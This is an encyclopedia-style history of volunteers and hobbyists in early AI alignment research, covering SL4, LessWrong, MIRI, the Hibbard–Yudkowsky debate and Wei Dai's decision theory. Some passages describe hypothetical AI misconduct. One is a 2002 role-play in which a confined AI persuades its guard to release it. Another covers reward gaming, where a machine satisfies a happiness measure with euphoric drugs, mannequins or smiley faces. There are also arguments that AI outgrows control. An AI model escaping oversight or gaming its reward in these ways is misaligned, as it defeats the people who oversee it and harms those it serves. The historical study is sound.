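# Volunteers and Hobbyists in Early AI Alignment Research

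## Background: alignment research before it was a profession

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend. Companies, universities and government institutes now pay people to work on it, but from the late 1990s to about 2019 unpaid people did much of the thinking. They argued on email lists, posted proofs on a web forum, helped out at a small American non-profit and entered a prize contest. Some were hobbyists, who worked on alignment in their spare time or while living on private means, and held no research post in the subject. Others were volunteers, who did unpaid work for an organisation, at its request or under its name. They mainly produced theory, mostly mathematical and philosophical research on idealised agents, a style now called agent foundations.

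### What "Friendly AI" meant

Before about 2014, people who worried about the alignment problem usually called it "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who was then 21, gave the fullest early account of the term in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He used it to mean that AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals act in ways that benefit humans and do not harm them. A short introduction for lay readers, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), had appeared on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's website a month earlier with much the same definition. It gave the machines in *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as examples of the opposite.

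The definition is about behaviour and leaves the internal design open. Yudkowsky was not proposing to copy the human instinct for friendship into a computer. But he ruled out many designs in advance. He thought an AI that could improve its own workings and add hardware might pass the human level very quickly, so any safeguard that depended on the machine being dim or misinformed would work for a while and then fail completely. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a machine by force, so safety would depend on getting its goals right.

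Yudkowsky wrote that if you asked twenty futurists what those goals should contain, you would get twenty answers. He proposed to reduce the disagreement by letting the right action depend on facts that the AI could find out for itself. He imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer deaths and disagree only about which rule would achieve that. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which rule is safer and apply it, so its programmers would never have to settle the dispute. This approach works well when people share a goal and dispute the evidence, but it helps much less when they want different things. Yudkowsky conceded that he had still not answered the question of what Friendly behaviour is.

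In a standard horror story about AI, someone asks a machine to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that everybody who hears the story immediately recognizes the outcome as unfriendly, so people already have the knowledge needed to judge it. He argued that an AI that fully understood that knowledge might need no crude rules, though giving it that understanding is the hard part. In 2004 he suggested that an AI should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. He called this idea coherent extrapolated volition. Burden and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that he left open how much agreement would be enough, and that he came to regard most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete.

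"Aligned" is a slightly broader term than the older "Friendly". Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. An AI that faithfully served a tyrant would be aligned with the tyrant, but nobody in 2001 would have called it Friendly.

### Why there were no jobs, and where people went instead

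Around 2000, almost no university or company employed anyone to study AI alignment. The subject did not look like research, because it had neither a formal theory nor a system to test ideas on. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and other writers had since extended the idea. The astronomer Martin Rees placed two of the best-known, Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge, at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or beyond it. Burden and colleagues, who take the risk seriously, call his scepticism perfectly reasonable given what existed then. Companies had even less reason to hire, because AI products did narrow jobs and no customer needed a theory of what goals a superhuman machine would have.

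Researchers in the neighbouring academic field of machine ethics mostly studied how to make much weaker machines behave decently, and they had little contact with the people working on alignment. Yudkowsky's way of writing can't have helped, since *Creating Friendly AI* used a large private vocabulary and cited very little of the existing work in AI, philosophy or psychology.

Money was the other obstacle. Anders Sandberg, who spent many years at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that academic funders prefer prestigious research that has a track record, a clear target and an obvious discipline, none of which the institute had when it began. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, initially for three years, to study the largest questions about humanity's future. The writer and philanthropist James Martin funded it with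 a small part of his gift of more than £70 million to Oxford, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

The institute's record supports Sandberg's account, although he is describing his own employer and an insider might be expected to complain about funders. Its first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, and for some years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, who felt pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. It hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. So even at a sympathetic institute in a rich university, anyone who wanted to do technical alignment work for a living had to wait six years for a post.

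Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was independent of any university, in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel). The organisation, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, now says that its original purpose was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that it turned to the alignment problem between 2000 and 2003.

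LessWrong, the public forum where much early alignment theory appeared, opened in 2009 and was officially about how to think clearly. Yudkowsky started it with essays he had written for Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson had led since 2006. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he was frustrated with how people reasoned on SL4, his earlier mailing list, and decided to teach the skills that safety research would need before going back to the research. The forum was a volunteer effort for years. Bloom (2019) recounts in *A brief history of LessWrong* that it had no full-time developers until a project called LessWrong 2.0 relaunched it.

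### Kinds of contributor

"Unpaid" covers several arrangements that have little in common except the missing salary.

Self-funded independent researchers lived on savings or other private income. They could spend years on one question, and nobody had to read the result. Employees and students who worked on alignment in their spare time were just as free to choose a subject but had far fewer hours to work on it. Some also had to consider their employers. Many of these people first met on the Extropians mailing list. In *History/archive of list*, a message to that list, Tim Freeman (1996) noted that a private list had let members speak with some confidence that their views would not reach their employers.

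Unlike the other two groups, volunteers had someone to report to. The Singularity Institute appointed a volunteer coordinator in September 2002 and announced a mailing list for volunteers the next month, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki. The institute's research associates also count as volunteers, since they were outside researchers who worked under its name without a salary, though it sometimes paid for their travel.

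From 2009 the institute hosted visiting fellows in small groups for one to three months at a time, giving them room, board and sometimes airfare, but no stipend. However, three people associated with the programme received $1,500 a month in addition to board, according to Karnofsky's (2011) notes of an interview with the institute's staff for the charity evaluator GiveWell.

Prize entrants took a different risk, doing the work before they knew whether they would be paid. The main contest of this sort, the AI Alignment Prize, began in late 2017.

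These categories describe arrangements, and one person could pass through several of them. They don't indicate qualifications, and people without credentials were not always unpaid. Yudkowsky, the best-known figure of the period, had no degree, but the Singularity Institute paid him through research grants from 2002 to 2005 and by salary from 2006. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), by a LessWrong member with no connection to the institute, documents these payments from its tax filings.

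His early pay cannot have been large, since the organisation held about $32,000 at the end of 2004. According to Karnofsky's notes, he earned about $80,000 a year by February 2011 and his colleague Anna Salamon earned $36,000, though both sides agreed to leave these figures as rough estimates. The survey has no data for 2000 and 2001, so it doesn't show how he supported himself in the institute's first two years. From 2002, he was a paid researcher with an unusual education rather than a hobbyist or volunteer.

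*SIAI—An Examination* describes the visiting fellows as graduate and undergraduate students in AI-related disciplines. People with formal training were thus often working in exchange for their board, while a man without a degree drew a salary at the same institute.

### Dates

Most of the exact dates here come from three chronologies on the Timelines wiki: the one for the institute already mentioned, *Timeline of AI safety*, and *Timeline of the rationality community*.

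| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1991 or 1992 | The Extropians mailing list begins, for people who hope that technology will transform the human condition |
| 15 January 1998 | Wei Dai, later the author of updateless decision theory, announces the everything-list, a mailing list on the idea that all possible worlds exist |
| 6 February 2000 | First message on SL4, a list that splits off from Extropians and becomes the first home of long discussions of Friendly AI |
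| 27 July 2000 | Founding of the Singularity Institute |
| 15 June 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* |
| September–October 2002 | The Singularity Institute appoints a volunteer coordinator and announces a volunteers' list |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
| November 2006 | Overcoming Bias opens |
| 2009 | LessWrong opens; the Singularity Institute starts its Visiting Fellows programme |
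| November 2012 | The Singularity Institute holds its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection |
| 30 January 2013 | The Singularity Institute announces its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, which brings the subject to a wide public |
| Late 2017 | The AI Alignment Prize begins |
| 2018 | The Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, opens |
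| 2019 | The AI Alignment Prize ends |

### What the surviving record can show

The work is very well documented for an amateur movement, because so much of it consisted of writing to strangers in public. An archived post shows what someone proposed, the name they used, the date and who answered. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which announces a tool for browsing the old messages, counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Most of the links in the messages no longer work.

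The public record is poorest for the earliest years. The Extropians list was private at first, and members needed a poster's permission to forward anything. Freeman concluded in 1996 that anything of value there was "essentially lost", and the public archive he pointed to was for the newer, open list. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) compared the reported lack of an archive of the early days to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Max More (1999), the president of the Extropy Institute, which ran the list, reassured him that he had practically all of the early material and believed that at least a couple of others did too. However, outsiders cannot check claims against private copies.

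Later material has survived partly because hobbyists preserved it. Wei Dai hosts an index of the Extropians messages. Deku-shrub, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, reassembled most of the Extropy Institute's magazine after the institute's website became slow and broken. In 2011, former members of the SL4 mailing list were still looking for a complete copy of it, and one had only the messages he had kept since 2002.

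Secondary accounts disagree on small points. LessWrong's own history dates its founding to February 2009, while the EA Forum, a sister site, gives early March. Burden and colleagues date the Singularity Institute's change of name to 2012, a year too early. These errors do little harm because a dated post or announcement usually shows the correct date.

Memory is harder to correct. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* describes SL4 splitting off from Extropians, but its writer doesn't remember how he joined Extropians. At Oxford, Bostrom is said to have won his funding by sitting next to Martin at a donors' dinner, a story Asterisk reports as institute lore. Sandberg warns that his history of the institute is neither unbiased nor complete. Recollections like these are good evidence of what it felt like to be there, but weak evidence of who had an idea first.

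People discussed alignment for years in shared houses and offices around San Francisco and Oxford, and on at least one closed mailing list about decision theory, but most of these private conversations are lost. Between 2005 and 2007, Yudkowsky worked on technical problems with Marcello Herreshoff, Nick Hay and Peter de Blanc. They published almost none of this work, partly because they feared it would help others build advanced AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. A published result may therefore draw heavily on the ideas of someone who isn't credited.

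The record is thinnest on people who left. According to LessWrong's history, many core members stopped posting around 2013, some because they now met in person and others because they were busy with other projects. For less prominent people, there is usually only a last message, which doesn't show whether they lost interest, ran out of money or found a job. Memoirs don't fill this gap, because most of the people who write them stayed.

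## Mailing lists, 1996 to 2008

Email lists gave people without an institution a cheap place to do research. A member wrote to a single address, software sent the message to every subscriber, and any of them could reply to the whole list. To take part in SL4, a newcomer only had to subscribe. No referee read messages before they went out, and the software saved a dated copy of each one on a public web page.

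On a mailing list, a critic could get an answer the same evening, while a journal would have needed months. Hibbard (2003) attacked the safety theory of the Singularity Institute (SIAI) in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, an email he sent from Wisconsin at 5:51 p.m. on 9 May. Less than five and a half hours later, Yudkowsky sent a reply that took the objections one by one. Both men also copied their messages to a second list, for people trying to build general AI, so a critic could reach both those people and the ones worried about AI at once.

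Quickly written replies were often rough. Yudkowsky said in June 2006 that he had mostly avoided quoting list arguments in a book chapter he was drafting, because nobody expects "emails composed in thirty minutes" to meet the standard of a journal paper. This was considerate, but it meant that positions defended only by email got neither criticism nor credit in print.

Nobody was responsible for summarizing what a thread had settled. An idea lasted if someone saved or developed it elsewhere. Hibbard saved his arguments with Yudkowsky on his university web pages, and Wei Dai's 2006 email about decision theory led to the theory he posted on LessWrong three years later. Otherwise, messages accumulated in date order and members repeated earlier discussions. One former reader called the repetition the worst part of SL4.

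### From Extropians to SL4

The Extropians list covered nearly anything to do with the future, as well as many other subjects. Timelines' *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* records threads Dai started there on the thermodynamics of a shell around a star and on the cost of weapons inspections in Iraq.

Yudkowsky meant SL4 to be narrower. He had argued on Extropians that most people can't think coherently about technology too far beyond what they already know. He measured the distance in "shock levels", from 0 for someone at ease with present-day technology to 4 for someone who can talk calmly about minds vastly greater than human ones. The new list was for discussion at level 4, hence its name.

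The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* gave readers a quick test, saying they had probably found their level when the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones looked flaky. The institute, which promoted nanotechnology, added that it wasn't endorsing any level as correct.

The scale was meant to measure how calmly a person could consider an idea. Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians list in 2000 that someone at level 2 should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He complained that almost everyone used the levels to describe what fascinated them, and thought he should probably revise the document to match that usage. In the LessWrong discussion *Shock levels are point estimates*, a self-described former Singularitarian made the point that someone can also be comfortable with an idea and think it false, and added that the people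 who consider higher levels more correct are those already at them.

The shock levels may have saved members from repeatedly explaining nanotechnology to newcomers. But they selected for calm about such ideas, not for ability in mathematics or programming. They may also have put off sceptics, who had little reason to join a list named after the highest level of a scale they didn't believe in.

Members also met in a chat room. According to SL4's instructions page, newcomers could expect to find a dozen or more people there at any hour, but a stranger who offered help might not know what the Singularity was. The room ran on the same machine as the Extropy Institute's chat room, and many people used both. Gordon Worley, an early member, later recalled it in writing as a lot of fun and a huge drain on his time.

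### Whether advanced AI is dangerous by default

According to Worley, the members argued a great deal about whether an AI at least as capable as a human would be safe by default, or dangerous unless someone found a way to make it safe. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and eventually persuaded Worley.

Yudkowsky had changed his mind first, in the years when the institute turned to the alignment problem. On 29 December 2004 he told SL4 that he had once been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He mentioned this while warning that the questions people keep asking can lead a thinker to focus on the wrong thing.

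Other members came to the same worry for different reasons. In April 2004 Elias Sinderson asked whether it was reasonable to assume that anyone could control a successful AI project. J. Andrew Rogers answered on 10 April with an argument about competition that didn't depend on the AI's goals. He argued that an AI is worth nothing unless its owner uses it, and that a stronger one is worth more. But the technology is cheap to build and easy to steal, so the owner soon has rivals, and a richer rival can build something stronger. An owner who keeps the AI small and secret gets overtaken, while one who expands it as fast as possible stays ahead for a while, but the AI eventually grows too strong for anyone to control. Rogers thought the average outcome would be almost the same either way.

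His argument assumes that AI is cheap to build and that it becomes uncontrollable past some level of ability. He didn't defend either assumption in that message. Rogers believed AI was somewhat more controllable than some other members thought. He also said the discussions so far had mostly shown that "control" means different things to different people.

In 2002, some list members role-played a confined AI trying to talk its human guard into releasing it. The experiment was informal and the participants kept the conversations secret, so it is weak evidence.

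Nobody assembled all this into one agreed statement of the case, so anyone who wanted one had to construct it. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who took part in the SL4 debates, praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, and he became the institute's director of research in 2007. Yet in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), after nine years of following the argument, he wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had still not seen "a clear logical argument" for the institute's view. His complaint was about exposition and doesn't show that the view is false.

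### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on machines that value happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center, worked mainly on visualising scientific data. In 2001 he proposed a way to make superhuman machines safe. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then permanently wire what those machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotion, so that human happiness rewards them and human unhappiness punishes them. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour brings it reward. Hibbard preferred his approach to rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he thought hopelessly ambiguous.

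His email of May 2003 also went on the web, as *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. It made four objections:

- The institute ignored politics. Corporations and governments would own the most powerful machines and would give them values such as profit and military power, unless a public movement forced them to do otherwise.
- Its design guidelines left words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" undefined.
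- It defined Friendliness in a way that only a superintelligence could work out, and specified no values to guide the machine's learning until then.
- It treated intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, which means revising probabilities as evidence comes in. Hibbard thought that learning from experience was more basic.

Yudkowsky accepted the second objection at once ("Yes, I know") and agreed that his theory would be unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI. He wouldn't compromise on Bayesian reasoning, and compared any alternative to a perpetual motion machine. He didn't yield on politics either. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger was that somebody would do it by accident. Large computers worried him because they might let people produce an AI by brute force without understanding it. He thought anyone who knew how to give a machine values could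 just as easily give it fair ones, so there was "nothing to fight over".

Goertzel suggested on 23 May that the real disagreement was about speed. Governments would have no time to act if an AI improved itself abruptly, which members called a hard takeoff, but gradual progress would allow inspection and peer review. Hibbard replied three days later that he expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and runaway growth. He also counted most SL4 members as opponents of regulation.

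Yudkowsky then asked for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the odds, and said that no advocate of regulation had yet managed to name one. Hibbard produced a draft on 29 May. It required any machine that learns, and that can perform at least some set number of operations per second (he guessed 10¹⁵), to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. Experts in human behaviour would train the part that recognises happiness. Powerful chips would detect when someone had joined them into a large cluster, and would stop working without an inspection certificate. An international body like the nuclear inspectorate would coordinate the checks. Hibbard admitted that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, and that professionals would have to refine the plan.

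Yudkowsky replied within two hours that a machine could satisfy the rule with a drug that makes people euphoric, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the rule would seem to work as long as the machine was too weak to replace humans. He added that Congress was dangerous because it couldn't understand how little it knew. Hibbard answered the next morning that a truly intelligent mind would build a model of what makes people happy in the long run, such as family, food, freedom and friends. He compared this to the way a baby's liking for milk and warmth grows into a rich attachment to its mother. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice and had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

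The argument resumed in June 2006 because Yudkowsky's draft chapter used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as a cautionary example. Yudkowsky asked whether Hibbard's machine would cover the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. He said he had singled out Hibbard because the idea had appeared in a peer-reviewed AI journal. It had actually appeared in *Computer Graphics*, and Hibbard calls the piece a column in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a dated list of his writings. Hibbard mainly objected that the example was absurd, since a machine clever enough to rule the world could surely tell a smiley from a person.

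Yudkowsky's answer, which Hibbard quoted at length in a message of 15 June, distinguishes telling two things apart from classifying them as the designers want. Suppose the training examples are human smiles, labelled plus, and dogs, cats, boats and cars, labelled minus. One rule that fits gives a plus only to smiling humans. Another gives a plus to anything shaped like a smile. The two rules agree on every training example but disagree on a smiley face. The machine can distinguish a smiley face from a person, but neither the picture nor the training shows which label its designers wanted. A bigger computer doesn't help, because both rules already fit every example.

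By 2004 Hibbard had replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning and earns its reward when people agree with its judgements. He argued that almost everyone agrees a smiley is not a human, so a machine that learned to match people's judgement would agree too. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, since the machine would now have to distinguish real agreement from tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard withdrew his earlier proposal to hard-wire the recogniser, although he wasn't sure it would inevitably fail. In September 2012 he posted a note called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", and he later wrote papers as an unsalaried associate of the institute he had attacked.

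Yudkowsky was right about the technical problem. A learned measure of what people want can fit all its training examples and still fail once a system finds new ways to score well, and researchers have since seen this happen in many real systems. He also noticed that Hibbard's defence used "reinforcement learning" so broadly, to include even evolution and the scientific method, that the failure of any particular algorithm could never be evidence against it.

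Hibbard was the better judge of who would build advanced AI. He predicted in 2003 that the most powerful systems would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" belonging to wealthy organisations, and large companies now train the leading models in data centres that cost billions. His idea of a computing threshold has also become law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although it measures total operations rather than speed. But the value that Hibbard wanted the law to impose was flawed, and if governments had enforced his draft faithfully, every large learning machine would have had the same flaw.

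### Wei Dai's case for holding back

Dai agreed with Yudkowsky that the technical problem was hard, but disagreed about what to do about it. The institute's stated mission at the time was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. On 23 October 2004 (as dated by Timelines), Dai started an SL4 thread called "SIAI's direction", in which he argued for holding back AI development because safety is technically so difficult.

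Dai's work in cryptography gave him reason to be cautious. He had written Crypto++, a widely used encryption library, and in 2002 he had described an attack on SSH2, a standard protocol for secure remote login. In a later forum comment he pointed out that cryptographers still make mistakes when they prove their schemes secure, even after decades of work on how to do it. He expected a proof that an AI design is Friendly to be harder and more error-prone, and he expected researchers not to have decades to refine the method. He also came to argue that research on Friendly AI might raise the risk of an unfriendly one.

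Getting everyone to hold back would be difficult. Rogers had argued on the same list six months earlier that a developer who goes slowly gets overtaken. Hibbard had called a ban technically impossible, because nobody could stop people from building outlaw machines as the technology matured. If only the careful developers stop, someone careless will get there first. Dai's argument is therefore much stronger as a reason to doubt the institute's plan than as an alternative plan.

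In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* (2012), Dai, himself a critic of the institute, observed that few of its critics agreed on what it should do instead. Their suggestions included computer security, better laws, mind uploading, raising human intelligence, and not worrying about the Singularity. The institute didn't change course. According to Timelines, its mission statement, rewritten in 2007, still began with developing safe, self-modifying AI.

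### The turn to teaching people how to think

Worley recalls that as the meaning of Friendly AI became clearer, the members realised they were too stupid to help with it, although many were by then convinced of the danger. He attributed this to bad reasoning, the cause of which wasn't obvious, rather than to a lack of intelligence. He says that in one exchange his own failure at basic Bayesian reasoning frustrated Yudkowsky so much that Yudkowsky ended up writing a guide to Bayes' theorem. The guide came out in 2003, and by that May Yudkowsky was referring Hibbard to it.

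This is one man's memory some twenty years later, and his "we" probably includes people who felt differently. Hibbard and Goertzel gave no sign that they thought they couldn't help.

A message from the time supports part of the story. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky wrote to SL4 on 30 April 2003 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them with a book on the theory and practice of rationality. The book presumably became the essays he later wrote for Overcoming Bias. So the move to teaching was partly an effort to recruit new people, though Yudkowsky may well have also wanted to improve the people he had.

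### How the lists faded

Worley remembers SL4 dying down after a couple of years as its members moved to the chat room, which emptied when Yudkowsky stopped coming. The list's archive suggests a slower decline. Hibbard's long argument took place in the list's fourth year, and Dai was still opening threads in 2008, the last on 7 September. His first LessWrong post followed in April 2009.

Blogs were easier for readers because they didn't have to subscribe. One SL4 reader commented on Overcoming Bias because he thought many of the people he wanted to reach wouldn't bother to join a list. By December 2009, SL4 was carrying news from other sites. One member copied over Salamon's (2009) *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, which was addressed to LessWrong's readers. In 2011 another member found that LessWrong was roughly a thousand times as active as SL4 and proposed closing the list. He unsubscribed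 soon afterwards, reporting that only spam had arrived since his last email.

A copy of SL4's archive survives on Dai's domain. *The Super-Intelligence (SI) speaks* (2008), an imaginary dialogue from the everything-list, is on a private website, in a version somebody rebuilt in 2018 with the email addresses hidden. Hibbard's pages are the easiest place to follow his dispute with Yudkowsky, but he cut at least one of Yudkowsky's messages down to an extract. Even where the text is complete, some arguments, such as Dai's, are spread over several lists and many years, and a reader has to piece them together.

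The lists also had a mixed audience, which their successor, LessWrong, lacked. When Yudkowsky answered Hibbard in June 2006, he sent the message to SL4, the Extropians' newer list, and the lists of the World Transhumanist Association and the AI builders, and asked all of their readers whether he was treating Hibbard fairly. LessWrong was better organised and far busier, but many of its readers first learned about the subject from Yudkowsky's essays.

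## Updateless decision theory: from mailing list to forum

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is Wei Dai's proposal that an agent choose the policy that looks best according to its prior beliefs, without first updating on what it observes. A policy specifies what the agent does for every input it might receive. Dai had the core idea by 2001 and worked on it for years on the everything-list. In August 2009 he posted a version on LessWrong that other people could use.

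### A programmer who retired early

Dai moved from China to the United States at the age of ten, speaking no English. He found it hard to make friends and spent the time reading and programming. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, a LessWrong essay, he recalls that he began to worry about an eventual AI takeover as a first-year computer science student, after reading Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He took no AI courses. He assumed that plenty of smarter and harder-working people would go into AI safety, so he chose applied cryptography, hoping to reduce the danger indirectly by making computer networks more secure.

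In 1998 he published b-money, a design for a currency that its users would track in a shared public ledger. According to Timelines, the paper that introduced Bitcoin cited b-money. He earned enough from a software product he had developed to stop working in his late twenties and do research as a hobby. He stayed away from universities, partly because a conference had sent him a peer review that made no sense to him.

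Dai describes himself as smart but not world-class. As an intern he struggled for three months to learn an algorithm for factoring large numbers, then met another intern who had mastered it in the same time and was already presenting an improvement. He thinks two other things may explain his success. He learned from cryptography to search his own proposals for flaws, which in that field are hard to find but also hard to deny once somebody points them out. He also had no employer, so he could think and say what he liked. He offers this only as a plausible answer and doesn't rule out luck. His account is also one successful man's view of himself, and it doesn't include sceptical people of independent means who didn't succeed.

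### The puzzle about observers

Dai came to decision theory through anthropic reasoning, drawing conclusions from the fact that you exist as an observer of a certain kind. The everything-list was a natural place for this because, if all possible universes exist, many of them contain someone with exactly your memories, and you can't tell which one you are from anything you see. *ANNOUNCE* (Dai, 1998), which invited people to join the list, included among its suggested topics what probabilities to give to the universes you might be in. To answer that, you first have to decide which observers you could have been, and there was no agreed way to do so.

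Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, proposed skipping the question. He imagined an oracle, a machine without feelings that answers questions to promote some goal. It simulates all possible worlds and finds every place where a copy of itself is about to answer the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen if all the copies gave it, and it gives the answer with the best total result. Dai thought people could do the same. Someone betting on a hidden coin exists both in worlds where it landed heads and in worlds where it landed tails. They needn't ask how likely heads is, because they can compare what happens if all their copies bet heads with what happens if they all bet tails.

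Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, objected that the bettor still needs to know how much weight each kind of world carries. Dai replied that reasoning about observers is meaningless without a decision theory, because you might as well believe anything if your beliefs don't affect what you do.

The next year, in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, Dai (2002) argued against the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers. In a simplified version of his example, four copies of you guess a binary digit of pi to win prizes for the original. Copies A1 and A2 see the correct digit, B1 and B2 see the wrong one, and no copy knows which group it is in. A correct guess wins a stereo if A2 makes it and a television if any other copy does. If all four guess the digit they see, A1 and A2 are right, and the original gets a television and a stereo. If all four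 guess the opposite, B1 and B2 are right, and the original gets two televisions.

You would rather have a television than a stereo, but you would rather have one of each than two televisions. If a copy thinks of itself as a random one of the four, it calculates that guessing the digit it sees gives it a quarter chance of a television and a quarter chance of a stereo, while guessing the opposite gives it a half chance of a television. So it guesses the opposite, and you end up with two televisions instead of one of each. Dai suggested that each copy should consider itself to be all four at once and compare the complete sets of prizes.

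Hal Finney, another programmer interested in cryptography, criticized the argument in detail over several messages. He argued that when copies can't affect each other, the values of their experiences should simply add up. Dai disputed one of Finney's steps but withdrew his own claim on 27 June, less than two weeks after making it, saying he had probably been using the assumption incorrectly. The withdrawal fits Dai's description of how he works. But he kept the method of comparing what happens when all copies act alike.

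But Dai didn't accept one consequence of the method. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. An agent that assumes its copies will act as it does cooperates with an exact copy of itself. The standard view was that betrayal is rational when the game is played only once, and Dai recalls adding complications to his theory until it gave the same answer. A framework he posted in August 2002 probably shows these complications. In it, an agent tests a strategy by supposing that all its copies follow that strategy and asking whether it would gain by being the only one to deviate. Against a cooperating copy, it would gain by betraying, so cooperation fails the test.

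In April of that year, Dai (2002), in *decision theory papers*, had asked how many members shared his interest in the subject. By 2006 he had a much simpler version. Dai (2006), in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, listed the steps that an ideal decision maker would take:

1. Identify the mathematical structure that corresponds to you at this moment.
2. Identify the larger structures that contain it.
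3. Decide which of those you care about.
4. For each option, deduce what would follow in each structure you care about.
5. Take the option whose consequences you prefer overall.

The procedure has no step for working out which structure you are in. The replies were about metaphysics. Brent Meeker, for instance, complained that Dai's decision maker was a mathematical structure and yet somehow stood outside it, making choices. Dai answered that no agent can work out its own decision without making it, because an AI with a method for predicting its own choices could do the opposite. Nobody in the thread tried the five steps on a decision problem.

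### Counterfactual mugging

LessWrong users discussed many decision problems. Decision theorists usually compare options by expected utility, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. They disagree about how the probabilities should depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that causal decision theorists consider what an act causes, while evidential decision theorists consider what it is evidence for, even if it doesn't cause the outcome.

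The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the choice can't change what is in the closed box, and usually leaves with $1,000.

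On 19 March 2009 Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong member, posted a harder case, *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, the forum's usual name for a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it gives you $10,000 only if it predicts you would have paid on tails. You first hear of the game when Omega tells you the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

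Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After the toss, an agent that updates on tails gives heads a probability of zero. It refuses to pay because paying now costs $100 and gains nothing. The same agent might have promised to pay if asked the day before.

Nesov ruled out the easy reasons to pay. You didn't know about the game, so you couldn't have signed a contract in advance to force yourself to pay. You will never meet Omega again, so you can't be paying to build a reputation. He also stipulated that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds of quantum physics, so hardly any other version of you collects the $10,000.

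In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a forum member called the post the biggest hornet's nest he had seen on LessWrong. One commenter invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If a fraction p of the beings you might meet are No-megas, paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 on average and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is the better policy as long as p is below about a third. The right policy therefore depends on what you expect to meet. This doesn't help the person in Nesov's story, who has met Omega and has no reason to think No-mega exists.

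Joshua Von Korff, who was outside the forum, had already thought of a very similar case. A comment under *counterfactual mugging* quotes the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's 2007 report of it. In Von Korff's example, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day and can choose whether to give to the beggar. Because the traveller goes out every day, generosity benefits him in the ordinary way over time. Nesov's version happens only once, so this reason for giving does not apply.

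### From "timeless" to "updateless"

Yudkowsky had told forum members that he had a "timeless decision theory" (TDT) that handled Newcomb's problem, but he hadn't published it. People discussed it anyway, and one reader asked how anyone could follow references to something only Yudkowsky had seen. Dai had little hope that Yudkowsky would publish a paper soon, so on 13 August 2009 he combined ideas from the forum with his own in *Towards a New Decision Theory*.

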